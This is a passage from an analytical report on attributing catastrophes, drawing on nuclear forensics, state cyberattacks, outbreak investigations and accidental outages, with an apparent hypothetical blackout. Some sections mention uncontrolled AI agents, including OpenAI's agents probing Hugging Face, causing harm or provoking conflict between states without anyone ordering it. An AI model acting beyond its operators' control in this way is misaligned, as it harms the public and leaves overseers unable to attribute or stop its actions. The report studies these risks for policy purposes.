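*The Sham of All Fears* (2013) explains that the 97% represents 36 of 37 attacks. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. A reader of that article asked how many of the attributions depended on terrorists admitting what they had done. This matters because the sponsor of a secret nuclear attack would want no one to claim it. Press had already pointed out that the United States firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda before the group claimed them, but one case cannot show how often that happens. The rates also measure only whether investigators named a group, not how quickly they did so. A culprit found after six months would count as a success in the data, but that would be too late for a government deciding whether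 to retaliate.

Other critics accept the reasoning about deliberate transfers but think it is too narrow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers theft more likely than deliberate transfer (*New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains*, 2013). Leah (2013), in the mostly favourable *Article Review 25*, objects that the material might come from an individual, such as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology abroad. In both cases, investigators could trace the material to a state whose leaders had not chosen to attack anyone.

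A reader asked Press about a harder case, in which a state arms terrorists and then blames a rogue part of its own security services. Press replied that no sane leader would stake the country's survival on an enraged enemy believing that story. This is a good answer about deterrence, but it is less reassuring about attribution because it assumes that the victim might well retaliate without finding out whether the story was true.

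### Nuclear material and software

The contrast with AI depends on nuclear material being scarce and carrying physical traces of its origin. The material is closely held rather than scarce. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put the world's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 1.39 million kilograms, and the amount needed for a crude bomb is smaller than the uncertainty in that estimate. But as far as anyone knows, only states can produce weapons material, and they hold nearly all of it.

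An AI model's weights may also be closely held until someone copies them. A careful inventory might reveal that uranium was stolen, but copying a model leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Once a developer has published the weights, there is no custody to investigate. Lieber and Press are optimistic because the list of suspects is short, but for a model with published weights it would include everyone with the file and enough computing power to run it.

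Nuclear material and AI models also leave different traces. Impurities in plutonium reflect the process that made it, and radioactive decay shows its age. An exact copy of a model contains the same numbers as the original, so it holds no record of where it has been. Because the copy is exact, investigators who recover the file could use hashing to confirm within minutes which published model it was. But the match would not identify the operator. Nuclear forensics has a milder form of this limitation, since isotopes may point to a reactor but not to the people who carried the material away from it.

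For rival governments, the more important difference seems to be who can check the evidence. Fallout crosses borders, so after an explosion many countries could collect debris and check an accusation in their own laboratories. An AI agent's transcripts stay with whoever stored them, and the companies that host AI models have no counterpart to the test-ban network, which sends every member the same data under an agreement made long before anyone needs it.

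Software has a clear advantage in speed because computers can search logs without waiting for wind, aircraft or radioactive decay. The day that OpenAI needed might not be enough for a nuclear laboratory to work out which fuel a bomb had used. But if the owner of the logs refuses to share them, other governments cannot collect the evidence by aircraft, as they might after a nuclear explosion.

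## How are cyberattacks attributed to states?

Investigators of state cyberattacks are used to working without the culprit's records, because a hostile intelligence agency does not hand over its logs. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, calls the work tedious but points out that, despite the usual pessimism, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. However, they took a long time, which is the greater concern for a disaster that spreads within hours.

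### Technical, operational and strategic questions

Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), which draws on interviews with investigators in companies and governments, describes attribution as a process of gradually reducing uncertainty on three levels. Technical analysts work out how the intruder got in and what the malicious software did. Operational analysts combine this with other intelligence and the political context, and test competing explanations of what kind of operation it was. At the strategic level, senior officials decide who was responsible and why, and are supposed to check the analysts' conclusions for weak assumptions.

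Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next. Investigators can use log files to establish how an intruder entered a network, but they can rarely infer a motive from code. A minister may therefore receive a lot of solid technical detail that is little help in judging whether a foreign government ordered the attack.

Rid and Buchanan write that attribution "is what states make of it". The more damage an attack does, the more effort a government will put into finding the culprit. The quality of the answer depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and the adversary's sophistication. A global catastrophe would bring in every available expert, but more people cannot fully make up for a lack of time. Rid and Buchanan warn that in a serious case, political events may outpace the investigation.

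### Clues and secret intelligence

Rid and Buchanan describe many kinds of clue, including these:

| Clue | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reused code | Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared rare modules with Duqu, a spying program | Many groups use the same common code |
| Servers | US prosecutors cited server records when they charged five Chinese officers in 2014 | The machines may belong to an innocent owner |
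| Working hours | The same officers' activity matched business hours in Shanghai | Easy to fake |
| Language | Careto, a spying program, contained Spanish slang | Fairly easy to fake |
| Mistakes | The man behind the drugs market Silk Road reused a username that led to his real name | Experienced organisations make fewer |
| Preparation | Testing Stuxnet required centrifuges like Iran's, which few governments could obtain | Shortens the list of suspects without naming one |

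Since every clue has a weakness, investigators look for several that agree. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, used registration records to connect a hacker's online name to a real person. Hartley then found the man's photo albums and used buildings and military hats in the pictures to trace him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing. Gathering it required no secret intelligence, but it was possible because the hacker had been remarkably careless.

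Governments have an advantage against more careful adversaries because they can draw on more kinds of sources. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American military and research networks discovered in 1998. The FBI was overwhelmed at first, but military intelligence joined the investigation in early 1999 and added intercepted communications, human informants and overhead images of suspect buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. These sources, more than the traces on the victims' computers, allowed investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

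The public sees little of the evidence behind these attributions. After hackers destroyed data at the film studio Sony Pictures in November 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea in its *Update in Sony Investigation*. It cited code and internet addresses that overlapped with earlier North Korean operations, and withheld other evidence to protect sources. The New York Times reported a month later that the NSA had penetrated North Korean networks in 2010. If so, the withheld evidence may well have been stronger than the published evidence, which was all that outsiders could assess.

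### From attack to public accusation

| Attack | Date | Public naming | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | US blames North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 days |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | UK blames North Korea in October, US on 18 December 2017 | 5 and 7 months |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | UK blames Russia, 15 February 2018 | Almost 8 months |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | UK, EU, US, Canada and others blame Russia, 10 May 2022 | 75 days |
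| Bybit | 21 February 2025 | US blames North Korea, 26 February 2025 | 5 days |

These delays are longer than governments needed to reach a conclusion. WannaCry, which locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted British hospitals, is a clear example. The Hill's *WH* recounts that security researchers almost immediately found links to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The Washington Post reported the NSA's attribution to North Korea in June, but the White House waited until December to blame North Korea publicly. Its homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, explained that a mistake would have been "more a damage to our national security than a boon". By then Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan agreed with the finding, and gathering that support presumably also took time.

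Ukraine's security service accused Russia within days of NotPetya, an attack that spread from Ukraine and destroyed data at companies around the world. The CIA had reportedly reached high confidence in Russia's guilt in November 2017, according to The Washington Times (2018), about three months before Britain publicly blamed Russia. When a government is at war with the suspect, it has less reason to wait, and other governments have more reason to want their own evidence.

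The timing of an announcement can also follow the diplomatic calendar. Viasat's satellite network lost service in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* cites new British and American intelligence, and appeared on the day allied cyber officials met at a conference in Wales. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022) has the same date. Viasat was more cautious. The Record's *EU, UK blame Russia for Ukraine satellite hack* quotes the company as recognising only that governments had identified "who they believe to be responsible".

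A public accusation can come much faster, as it did after the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI made its accusation five days after the theft and used the announcement to ask other companies to block the stolen funds. Transfers of most cryptocurrencies appear on a public ledger, which an independent investigator had used to connect the theft to Lazarus on the day it happened. Five days is still much longer than the few hours available in the blackout example.

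The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* from EuRepoC, a European research group that records cyberattacks, covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* shows that most attributions come within four months of an incident's start, although some take 50 months or longer. These include attributions by companies and by hackers who claim their own attacks, while official and legal attributions tend to take longer. EuRepoC also finds that attribution is getting faster on average, but some of that change may appear only because recent incidents have not yet had time to produce a late attribution.

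The delays look longer when only official attributions are counted. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) gives dates for nine operations by one unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Britain publicly attributed them between about four months and more than four years after the attacks, with a median delay of about eight months. The two longest delays, of about 50 and 38 months, were for attacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine. Britain apparently chose to attribute both in February 2020, along with a newer attack on Georgia. Technical difficulty probably does not explain the delays, since the security company iSIGHT had linked the first blackout to the same hackers within weeks.

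### The false flag at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, malware later called Olympic Destroyer shut down display screens, Wi-Fi and the ticketing website just before the Winter Olympics opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* notes that the organisers restored their systems within several hours but declined to name a suspect.

Researchers elsewhere soon reported evidence pointing to three different countries. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, by researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky, recounts the first few days. Cisco's researchers noticed similarities to NotPetya, which pointed to Russia. On 12 February the Israeli company Intezer announced links to Chinese groups. Others found code resembling that of Lazarus, which pointed to North Korea. Microsoft reported that the software used a particular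 hacking tool but retracted the claim a couple of days later.

The contradictions made some investigators cautious. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (14 February 2018) did not attribute the attack to anyone, and suggested that so many unrelated similarities might be a false flag.

The planted evidence pointed strongly to North Korea. Kaspersky's automated comparison tool examined a hidden record of the programming tools used to build the software, which can act as a fingerprint. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) reports a 100% match with Lazarus and no match with any other known file. But the company's researchers had doubts, because Lazarus did not usually work this way and North Korea had little reason to attack a ceremony that Kim Jong Un's sister was attending. They checked the fingerprint by hand and found that it did not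 fit the code, so someone must have copied it from Lazarus. Kaspersky published this finding on 8 March, 27 days after the attack.

Kaspersky is a Russian company, so it might seem to have had a conflict of interest when it helped to clear North Korea without naming the real culprit. But Cisco's researchers had already reached very similar conclusions about the false clues, and Kaspersky did mention methods associated with Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. This was close to the attribution Western governments eventually made, since they identify Sofacy with one unit of the GRU and blamed another.

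American intelligence had attributed the attack sooner. About two weeks after the ceremony, anonymous officials told The Washington Post that the GRU had carried it out and tried to make it look North Korean. The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018) adds that, according to an intelligence report, the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic computers by early February. The false flag might mislead people who had only the software to examine, but it would have worked much less well against an agency that could watch the attackers' other activity.

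Schneier complained at the time, in *Russians Hacked the Olympics* (2018), that the public could not check what the officials said. Official confirmation came on 19 October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack, when Britain named the GRU and the United States announced charges against six GRU officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) thanks Ukraine, South Korea, New Zealand, Georgia, Britain and several technology companies for their help. Britain expressed high confidence that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible, combining a confidence level with a probability, which American analysts must state in separate sentences.

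Governments later attributed the Olympics attack, which counts against the view of Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* quotes him as saying, "Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible." The history still supports caution about any single clue, however precise.

A perfect match can be weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose investigators start with a 20% probability that North Korea is responsible. Its own software would carry the fingerprint 90% of the time, while another attacker's would match by chance once in a thousand cases. If nobody ever forges fingerprints, a match raises the probability that North Korea is responsible to 99.6%. If 5% of other attackers would forge this one, the probability rises to only 82%, and if 30% would, it rises to only 43%. The likelihood of forgery then matters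 far more than how closely the fingerprint matches, and no laboratory can measure that likelihood.

### Catalytic war

Analysts suggested that Russia was taking revenge for the doping ban on its Olympic team. Schneier found this unconvincing, because an attacker seeking revenge has no obvious reason to frame North Korea. He admitted that he didn't know the motive, but guessed that the aim was to disrupt relations between the two Koreas and the United States.

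Cold War strategists called the extreme version of that fear "catalytic war", in which a third party deliberately provokes two powers into fighting each other. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, discussed the possibility in *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960, when the worry was that a smaller country might start a war between the superpowers.

Edwards (2017) applies the idea in a mathematical model of cyber conflict, in which a victim decides whether to blame and punish a suspect. The victim's best choice depends on how much it knows, how vulnerable the attacker is, what each outcome is worth and what each side believes about the other. Edwards uses the model to examine, among other things, when a mischievous third party or an accident can undermine peace. The accident case matters most for AI, because an uncontrolled agent could set two states against each other without anyone planning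 it.

Something like this happened on a small scale in February 1998. While the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators found that the culprits were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli who had been coaching them. The timing was enough to make Iraq the obvious suspect, without anyone framing it. China could just as easily become the obvious suspect if an AI agent caused a blackout during a crisis over Taiwan.

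States' reactions so far have been fairly reassuring. None of the cyberattacks in the table led the victim's government to retaliate with military force against the country it blamed. Most governments waited, which left time for false explanations to be disproved. But those attacks killed few people, if any. A government that saw deaths doubling every few hours might have to act during the first days. In the first days after the Olympic attack, respectable researchers were pointing to three different countries.

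### What AI agents change

Several of the clues in Rid and Buchanan's account depend on the attackers being human, such as their office hours, mistyped commands and native language. An AI agent can work all night and is fluent in many languages. It can also write new code for each task, so investigators may find less reused software of the kind that connected Duqu to Stuxnet. If many groups run the same few models, their operations may also look alike.

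Hugging Face's experience supports this worry, since recognising the intruder as an AI agent did not reveal who operated it. Lugoloobi and colleagues' results support it too, since their classifiers performed poorly on agents whose harness was new to the classifiers.

Other evidence suggests that groups will remain recognisable. CISA found that attackers who use AI agents keep to familiar techniques, but this helps defenders more than it helps attribution, because techniques that many groups share don't identify any one of them. More usefully, outside experts recognised OpenAI's agents from their behaviour in the May probing of Hugging Face, and Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign it found in 2025 to a Chinese state group. Someone still has to choose the targets and pay for the machines, and the agent may leave records with a hosting company that a human hacker would not.

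AI has also begun to speed up the analysis, as it did for Hugging Face, but the AI agents that METR and Anthropic used to search transcripts were not fully reliable. Automated analysis may also miss forged evidence. In the Olympic Destroyer case, an automated comparison failed to detect the forged fingerprint, and people discovered the forgery because the motive made no sense to them. A current AI model could probably do the same check in minutes if someone thought to ask for it.

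Faster analysis would shorten only some of the delays. In the WannaCry case, technical links appeared almost at once and the NSA had reached its conclusion by June, so the remaining six months of delay were not spent analysing code. The NotPetya delay is less clear, because the CIA may have spent the months until November analysing evidence or waiting for a source to provide it. AI can help with the analysis but would do little to shorten the wait for a source.

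Secret intelligence may work less well when nobody ordered the attack. Intercepted conversations are valuable because they can reveal who ordered an attack, but the operator of an uncontrolled agent never ordered one. A spy listening to OpenAI's leaders in mid-July 2026 might have learned that they intended no harm, but would have been wrong to conclude from that that the agents belonged to someone else.

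## How is an outbreak's origin determined?

Epidemiologists rely on patients, samples and maps to trace an outbreak. They rarely expect an intercepted conversation to solve a case, because often nobody ordered the harm. As in the blackout, officials have to respond before they know the cause.

### Cases, maps and genomes

Investigators first write a case definition, a rule for deciding who counts as a patient. *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by an advisory group to the World Health Organization, gives the early Chinese definition for COVID-19. A suspected patient had to have pneumonia with fever, certain signs on a lung scan, an abnormal white cell count and no improvement after three days of antibiotics. A link to the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, or contact with a similar patient, could replace the last requirement. The definition excluded many other illnesses,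 but it missed mild cases and made people connected to the market more likely to be counted.

Investigators then plot the cases by date and place. If the cases form one sharp peak, the patients probably shared an exposure, whereas a disease that passes from person to person usually produces a longer rise. A map may show what else the patients had in common. Investigators knew of 174 people in Wuhan whose symptoms began in 2019. Among those with a recorded history, about 33% had a link to the Huanan market, 23% to another market and 45% to no market. Many of the people without a link lived near the Huanan market, though patients there may have been easier to find. The advisory group concluded that the market had helped the virus spread, but not that the first infection happened there.

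A virus's genome changes slightly as it spreads, so investigators can compare genomes to estimate how closely two samples are related. The closest known bat viruses share 96 to 97% of their genome with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. American intelligence analysts expected a direct ancestor to be more than 99% similar, so these bat viruses are at most relatives of the source.

Chinese scientists also tested stored blood from 32,484 Wuhan donors for signs of earlier infection and reported no antibodies to the virus. That makes a large hidden outbreak unlikely, but a small one could have been missed. Even if the test were perfect and the donors typical of the city, this result would be consistent with up to about 1 infection per 11,000 people (3 ÷ 32,484, at 95% confidence), or about 1,000 people in a city of 11 million.

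Health officials act before these results arrive. Isolating patients is worthwhile whatever the outbreak's origin, and early estimates suggested that each patient in Wuhan infected two to four others. But emergency measures can destroy evidence. The authorities closed and disinfected the Huanan market on 1 January 2020, and many of its animals were probably gone before anyone could test them. Wiping a computer that an AI agent had used would create the same problem.

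Most outbreak investigations don't look for a culprit. *Methods used in microbial forensics and epidemiological investigations for stronger health systems* explains that they assume a natural cause and stop once they understand the source and how the disease spreads. Microbial forensics treats an outbreak as a possible crime and adds an attribution stage, which can begin only after someone becomes suspicious.

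### Four investigations and their delays

| Outbreak | Time taken | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Salmonella in Oregon, 1984 | About a year to find the culprits | Too little suspicion |
| Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 13 years to an official admission, 15 to a published reconstruction | State denial |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | Almost 7 years to name the alleged culprit | Limits of the science |
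| Cholera in Haiti, 2010 | 10 months to a close genetic match, almost 6 years to an admission | Institutional reluctance |

In September and October 1984, 751 people in and around The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, caught salmonella. Health officials soon traced the infections to restaurant salad bars. They considered sabotage but saw no obvious motive, and nobody had claimed responsibility, so they concluded that infected restaurant workers had probably contaminated the food.

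Members of a nearby commune led by the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had caused the outbreak, hoping to keep voters away from a county election. A congressman publicly accused the commune in February 1985 but had no proof. Then the commune's leaders quarrelled, and that September Rajneesh accused his former secretary. Police searched the commune's laboratory and found bacteria that matched the outbreak strain. The match was excellent evidence, but the police found it only because an insider had told them where to look.

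The Soviet Union's anthrax outbreak had the opposite problem, because foreign governments were suspicious within a year but could not investigate. At least 66 people died in the city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated medical records. But two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes. These later showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, which contaminated meat could not easily explain.

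President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in May 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then visited the city and asked survivors and relatives where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, downwind of a military laboratory, and farm animals had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team published its map of the cases in 1994. Earlier, when his main sources were Soviet officials, Meselson had found the Soviet explanation plausible.

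In the American case, the letters proved intent. Someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in September and October 2001, and five people died. Scientists soon identified the strain as one used in research, but many laboratories had it. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of it. Researchers found four rare genetic variants in the letters' contents, and only eight of the samples had all four. Those eight came from a single flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory in Maryland.

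Meanwhile the attorney general had publicly called another scientist, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest". The Justice Department later cleared Hatfill and agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Ivins died in July 2008, before any trial, and the following week the department named him as the only culprit.

The National Academies reviewed the FBI's science in 2011 and found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source but not conclusive, partly because the same variants might have arisen independently in another culture. Genetics also could not show which of the many people with access to the flask had used it, so the Justice Department relied on circumstantial evidence, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory.

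In Haiti, scientists moved faster than the institution responsible. Cholera broke out in October 2010 and killed about 10,000 people. Suspicion soon fell on sewage from a UN base whose peacekeepers had just arrived from Nepal, where cholera was present. Some international health officials said that finding the source was not a priority. They had a serious argument, since treatment did not depend on knowing the source and rioters attacked peacekeepers that November.

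The French epidemiologist Renaud Piarroux investigated anyway and traced the first cases to the area around the base. In May 2011, a panel appointed by the UN found that human waste had carried a South Asian strain into the river system, but it declined to blame any person or group. A study published that August found the Haitian bacteria almost identical to samples from Nepal. The UN did not acknowledge a role until August 2016. It had been both a suspect and a source of authoritative advice about the outbreak, and an AI developer that helps investigate its own model is in a similar position.

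### The unfinished COVID-19 inquiry

The inquiry into COVID-19 has met several of these obstacles at once. WHO's advisory group, a panel of 27 experts known as SAGO, published its assessment on 27 June 2025 after more than three years of work:

| Hypothesis | SAGO's judgment |
|---|---|
| Natural spread from animals to people | Best supported, but nobody has identified an animal that passed the virus on |
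| Accident in a laboratory or during field research | Impossible to assess without more information; still open |
| Imported frozen products | No new evidence in its favour |
| Deliberate manipulation followed by a laboratory leak | Not supported by the scientific evidence |

SAGO had no original raw data from any source. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, but China had not provided them (WHO, 2025). WHO had also asked the German and American governments for information, including the data behind government reports on the origin, and had not received everything it needed.

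These gaps affect some hypotheses more than others. SAGO found no evidence of a laboratory accident beyond speculation, but this is only weak evidence against one, because investigators haven't been allowed to see the records that might document it. Genomes and market samples were easier to obtain, and they bear mostly on the natural explanation. SAGO's preference for that explanation is reasonable, but it could change if the laboratory records became available.

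Not all of SAGO's members backed the report. Three, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth did the same and resigned two weeks before publication. In April 2026, WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* listed 24 experts for the next two years. One works in Hong Kong but none work in mainland China, which may make it harder to persuade the Chinese government of any later finding. By August the group had 25 members and planned to continue its work on the virus, according to Europa Press' *Una investigadora del ISCIII se incorpora al grupo asesor de la OMS* (2026).

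The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19, but US intelligence agencies remain divided. On 18 June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents that ODNI's *Reports & Publications 2026* describes as evidence that officials suppressed the truth about the virus's "lab-leak origins".

The documents do not prove that. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* reports that the central one, a May 2020 assessment by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, gave equal weight to a laboratory and a natural origin. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, the assessment shows that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the means for such an accident, but not that one occurred. The FBI and the Department of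 Energy lean towards a laboratory incident, and the CIA now does too, with low confidence. The National Intelligence Council and four other agencies have judged a natural origin more likely.

The argument is now about what remains secret. Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reports that a retired CIA officer disputes ODNI's claim that it cannot release more. The officer says the intelligence reports were still readable after censors removed the sensitive parts. Seven years after the first known cases, outsiders still cannot check much of the evidence held by either government.

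### Scoring suspicious outbreaks

A checklist might have helped the officials in Oregon take sabotage more seriously. Researchers have published several checklists that award points for suspicious features. The best known, by Grunow and Finke, covers the political and military situation as well as the pathogen and the pattern of illness, according to *Mathematical models and analysis tools for risk assessment of unnatural epidemics*.

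Scoring schemes for telling unnatural outbreaks from natural ones have a poor record. *Converging and emerging threats to health security* reports that few people in public health know one such scheme, the Grunow-Finke checklist, and that it often failed to recognise unnatural outbreaks when researchers tried it on past events. According to *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism*, the designers of such schemes chose their criteria and weights with hindsight and had not shown that the schemes work on an outbreak in progress. The paper advises against using the schemes alone.

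One attempt to score the origin of COVID-19 shows how much these schemes depend on judgment. *Analysis of COVID-19 outbreak origin in China in 2019 using differentiation method* gave an accidental release 17 points and a natural outbreak of a new or returning disease 12. Its method has a category for accidents, which two older methods lack. The two explanations scored the same on all but five items. Those five included the location and distribution of the people at risk, and one of them did not apply to a natural outbreak.

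*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* instead draws on seven past outbreaks linked to laboratories. It identifies 33 warning signs, such as an unusual strain or earlier safety incidents, and finds between 13 and 19 of them in each outbreak. Some of the signs, such as misinformation, are common in natural outbreaks too. Counting signs only in laboratory outbreaks therefore cannot distinguish an accident from a natural outbreak, just as machine speed could not distinguish a state's agent from an uncontrolled one.

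### Tracing engineered DNA

If someone has engineered an organism, its DNA may contain clues to the laboratory responsible. Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in several ways, and *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* explains that their training, habits and resources influence which one they choose. In *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, Nielsen and Voigt (2018) found that a combination of many individually common choices could identify a laboratory, often without any single "smoking gun".

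Accuracy has improved since that first study. The later results come from Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, and Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021), in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*:

| Study | Correct laboratory named first | Correct laboratory in the top ten |
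|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70% | No figure given here |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |

An accuracy of 70% is impressive with more than 1,300 laboratories to choose from, as in the second study. But the methods are trained on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that laboratories had deposited in a public collection, and can identify only laboratories in their training data. If there were a 30% chance that the responsible laboratory was among them, a method that was right 70% of the time would identify it in only 21% of cases. Alley and colleagues therefore also worked on measuring how far to trust each prediction, so that investigators could weigh it against other evidence.

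Genetic data may also fail to show that anyone engineered an organism. Part of the dispute over COVID-19's origin concerns a feature of the virus called the furin cleavage site. Similar sites occur naturally in other coronaviruses, but scientists have also inserted them in laboratories, so the site's presence does not show whether the virus was engineered. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* warns against treating genomic data alone as proof of an accident or an attack.

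None of these studies claims that DNA could reveal whether an AI system had helped design it. The methods rely on detecting a laboratory's design habits, and it is unclear what would remain of those habits if an AI made the choices. Some researchers have proposed that AI design tools put a hidden mark in their outputs, but that would help only with tools whose makers had adopted it. Records held by the AI's developer or on the laboratory's computers seem more likely to show whether an AI was involved.

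### The 24-hour duty and the UN's investigators

States have agreed a deadline for telling the world about an outbreak. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require a government to assess reports of an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event may be an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. The test has four questions:

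- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Two positive answers are enough, and a few diseases, such as smallpox, always qualify.

A government cannot use uncertainty about the cause as a reason to delay notification, because the duty applies whatever the origin. This makes sense for any disaster in which attribution will be slow. But the rules allow a government up to three days to notify WHO, and most AI incidents would fall outside them because they do not cause disease.

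WHO can also ask a government about reports from other sources, and the government should send at least a first reply within 24 hours. WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January. WHO cannot punish a late answer or send inspectors without permission.

Any UN member state can report a possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons to the Secretary-General under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, an arrangement that the General Assembly approved in 1987. The Secretary-General can then send a team drawn from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors, and the team needs the consent of the country it wants to enter.

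Secretaries-General have used the Mechanism for alleged chemical attacks but, as far as is publicly known, never for a biological one. Investigators can wait months for access. Syria's government requested an investigation in March 2013, but arguments over its terms kept the team out until 18 August. Three days later, a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Although the team was already in Damascus, it took five days to reach the area. On 16 September, 26 days after the attack, it reported clear evidence of the nerve agent sarin.

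The team's mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible. Other chemical-weapons investigators were later given that task. The Mechanism also covers only the alleged use of a weapon. If an uncontrolled agent or a laboratory accident caused an outbreak, a state could invoke the Mechanism only by alleging that someone had carried out an attack.

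## How quickly are accidents and false alarms recognised?

The blackout might not be an attack. Phone networks, markets and power grids have all failed in ways that looked like attacks for the first few hours but turned out to be mostly mistakes. Officials could often discount an attack within a day, but they usually needed weeks or months to explain fully what had gone wrong.

### Failures that looked like attacks

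On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and recovered much of the loss almost as fast. Traders suspected a typing error, and some people suspected hackers. Twelve days after this "Flash Crash", the two American market regulators reported no evidence of either, but would not completely rule them out. In their full report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, they mainly blamed a fund company's automated program, which was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion in a nervous market. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when high-speed traders raised the volume by passing the contracts back and forth among themselves.

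Even that explanation was incomplete. In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, an individual trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. Economists disagree about how much his orders mattered, but the public did not learn for almost five years that an event explained as an accident had involved deliberate manipulation.

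The AT&T outage of 22 February 2024 cut off mobile phones across the United States. Two strong solar flares had erupted overnight, so some people blamed the sun, while federal agencies looked for signs of an attack. That evening AT&T attributed the outage to an incorrect process it had used while expanding its network. Five months later, the telecommunications regulator confirmed that AT&T had made a configuration error, and found that the outage had blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to the emergency number.

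CrowdStrike, a security company, recognised its mistake even faster. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. About five and a half hours after the release, its chief executive publicly blamed a defect in the update and said there had been no cyberattack. The company published its full technical analysis on 6 August. The disruption continued after the cause was known, because staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

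The closest real case to the hypothetical blackout happened at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. News organisations reported that Portugal's grid operator had blamed a rare atmospheric phenomenon, but the operator denied saying this. The next day Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said it had found no sign of an intrusion into its control systems. Spain's prime minister still would not rule out any explanation, and a judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. On 17 June, 50 days after the blackout, the Spanish government reported that excessive voltage had made power plants disconnect one after another, and that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. It blamed both Red Eléctrica's planning and power plants that had not controlled voltage as they should have. Red Eléctrica and the power companies blamed each other.

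These cases can't show how often an alarming failure is an accident, because they were chosen for how they turned out. The Viasat outage also began as an unexplained loss of service, but governments later attributed it to Russia.

### The grounding of American flights

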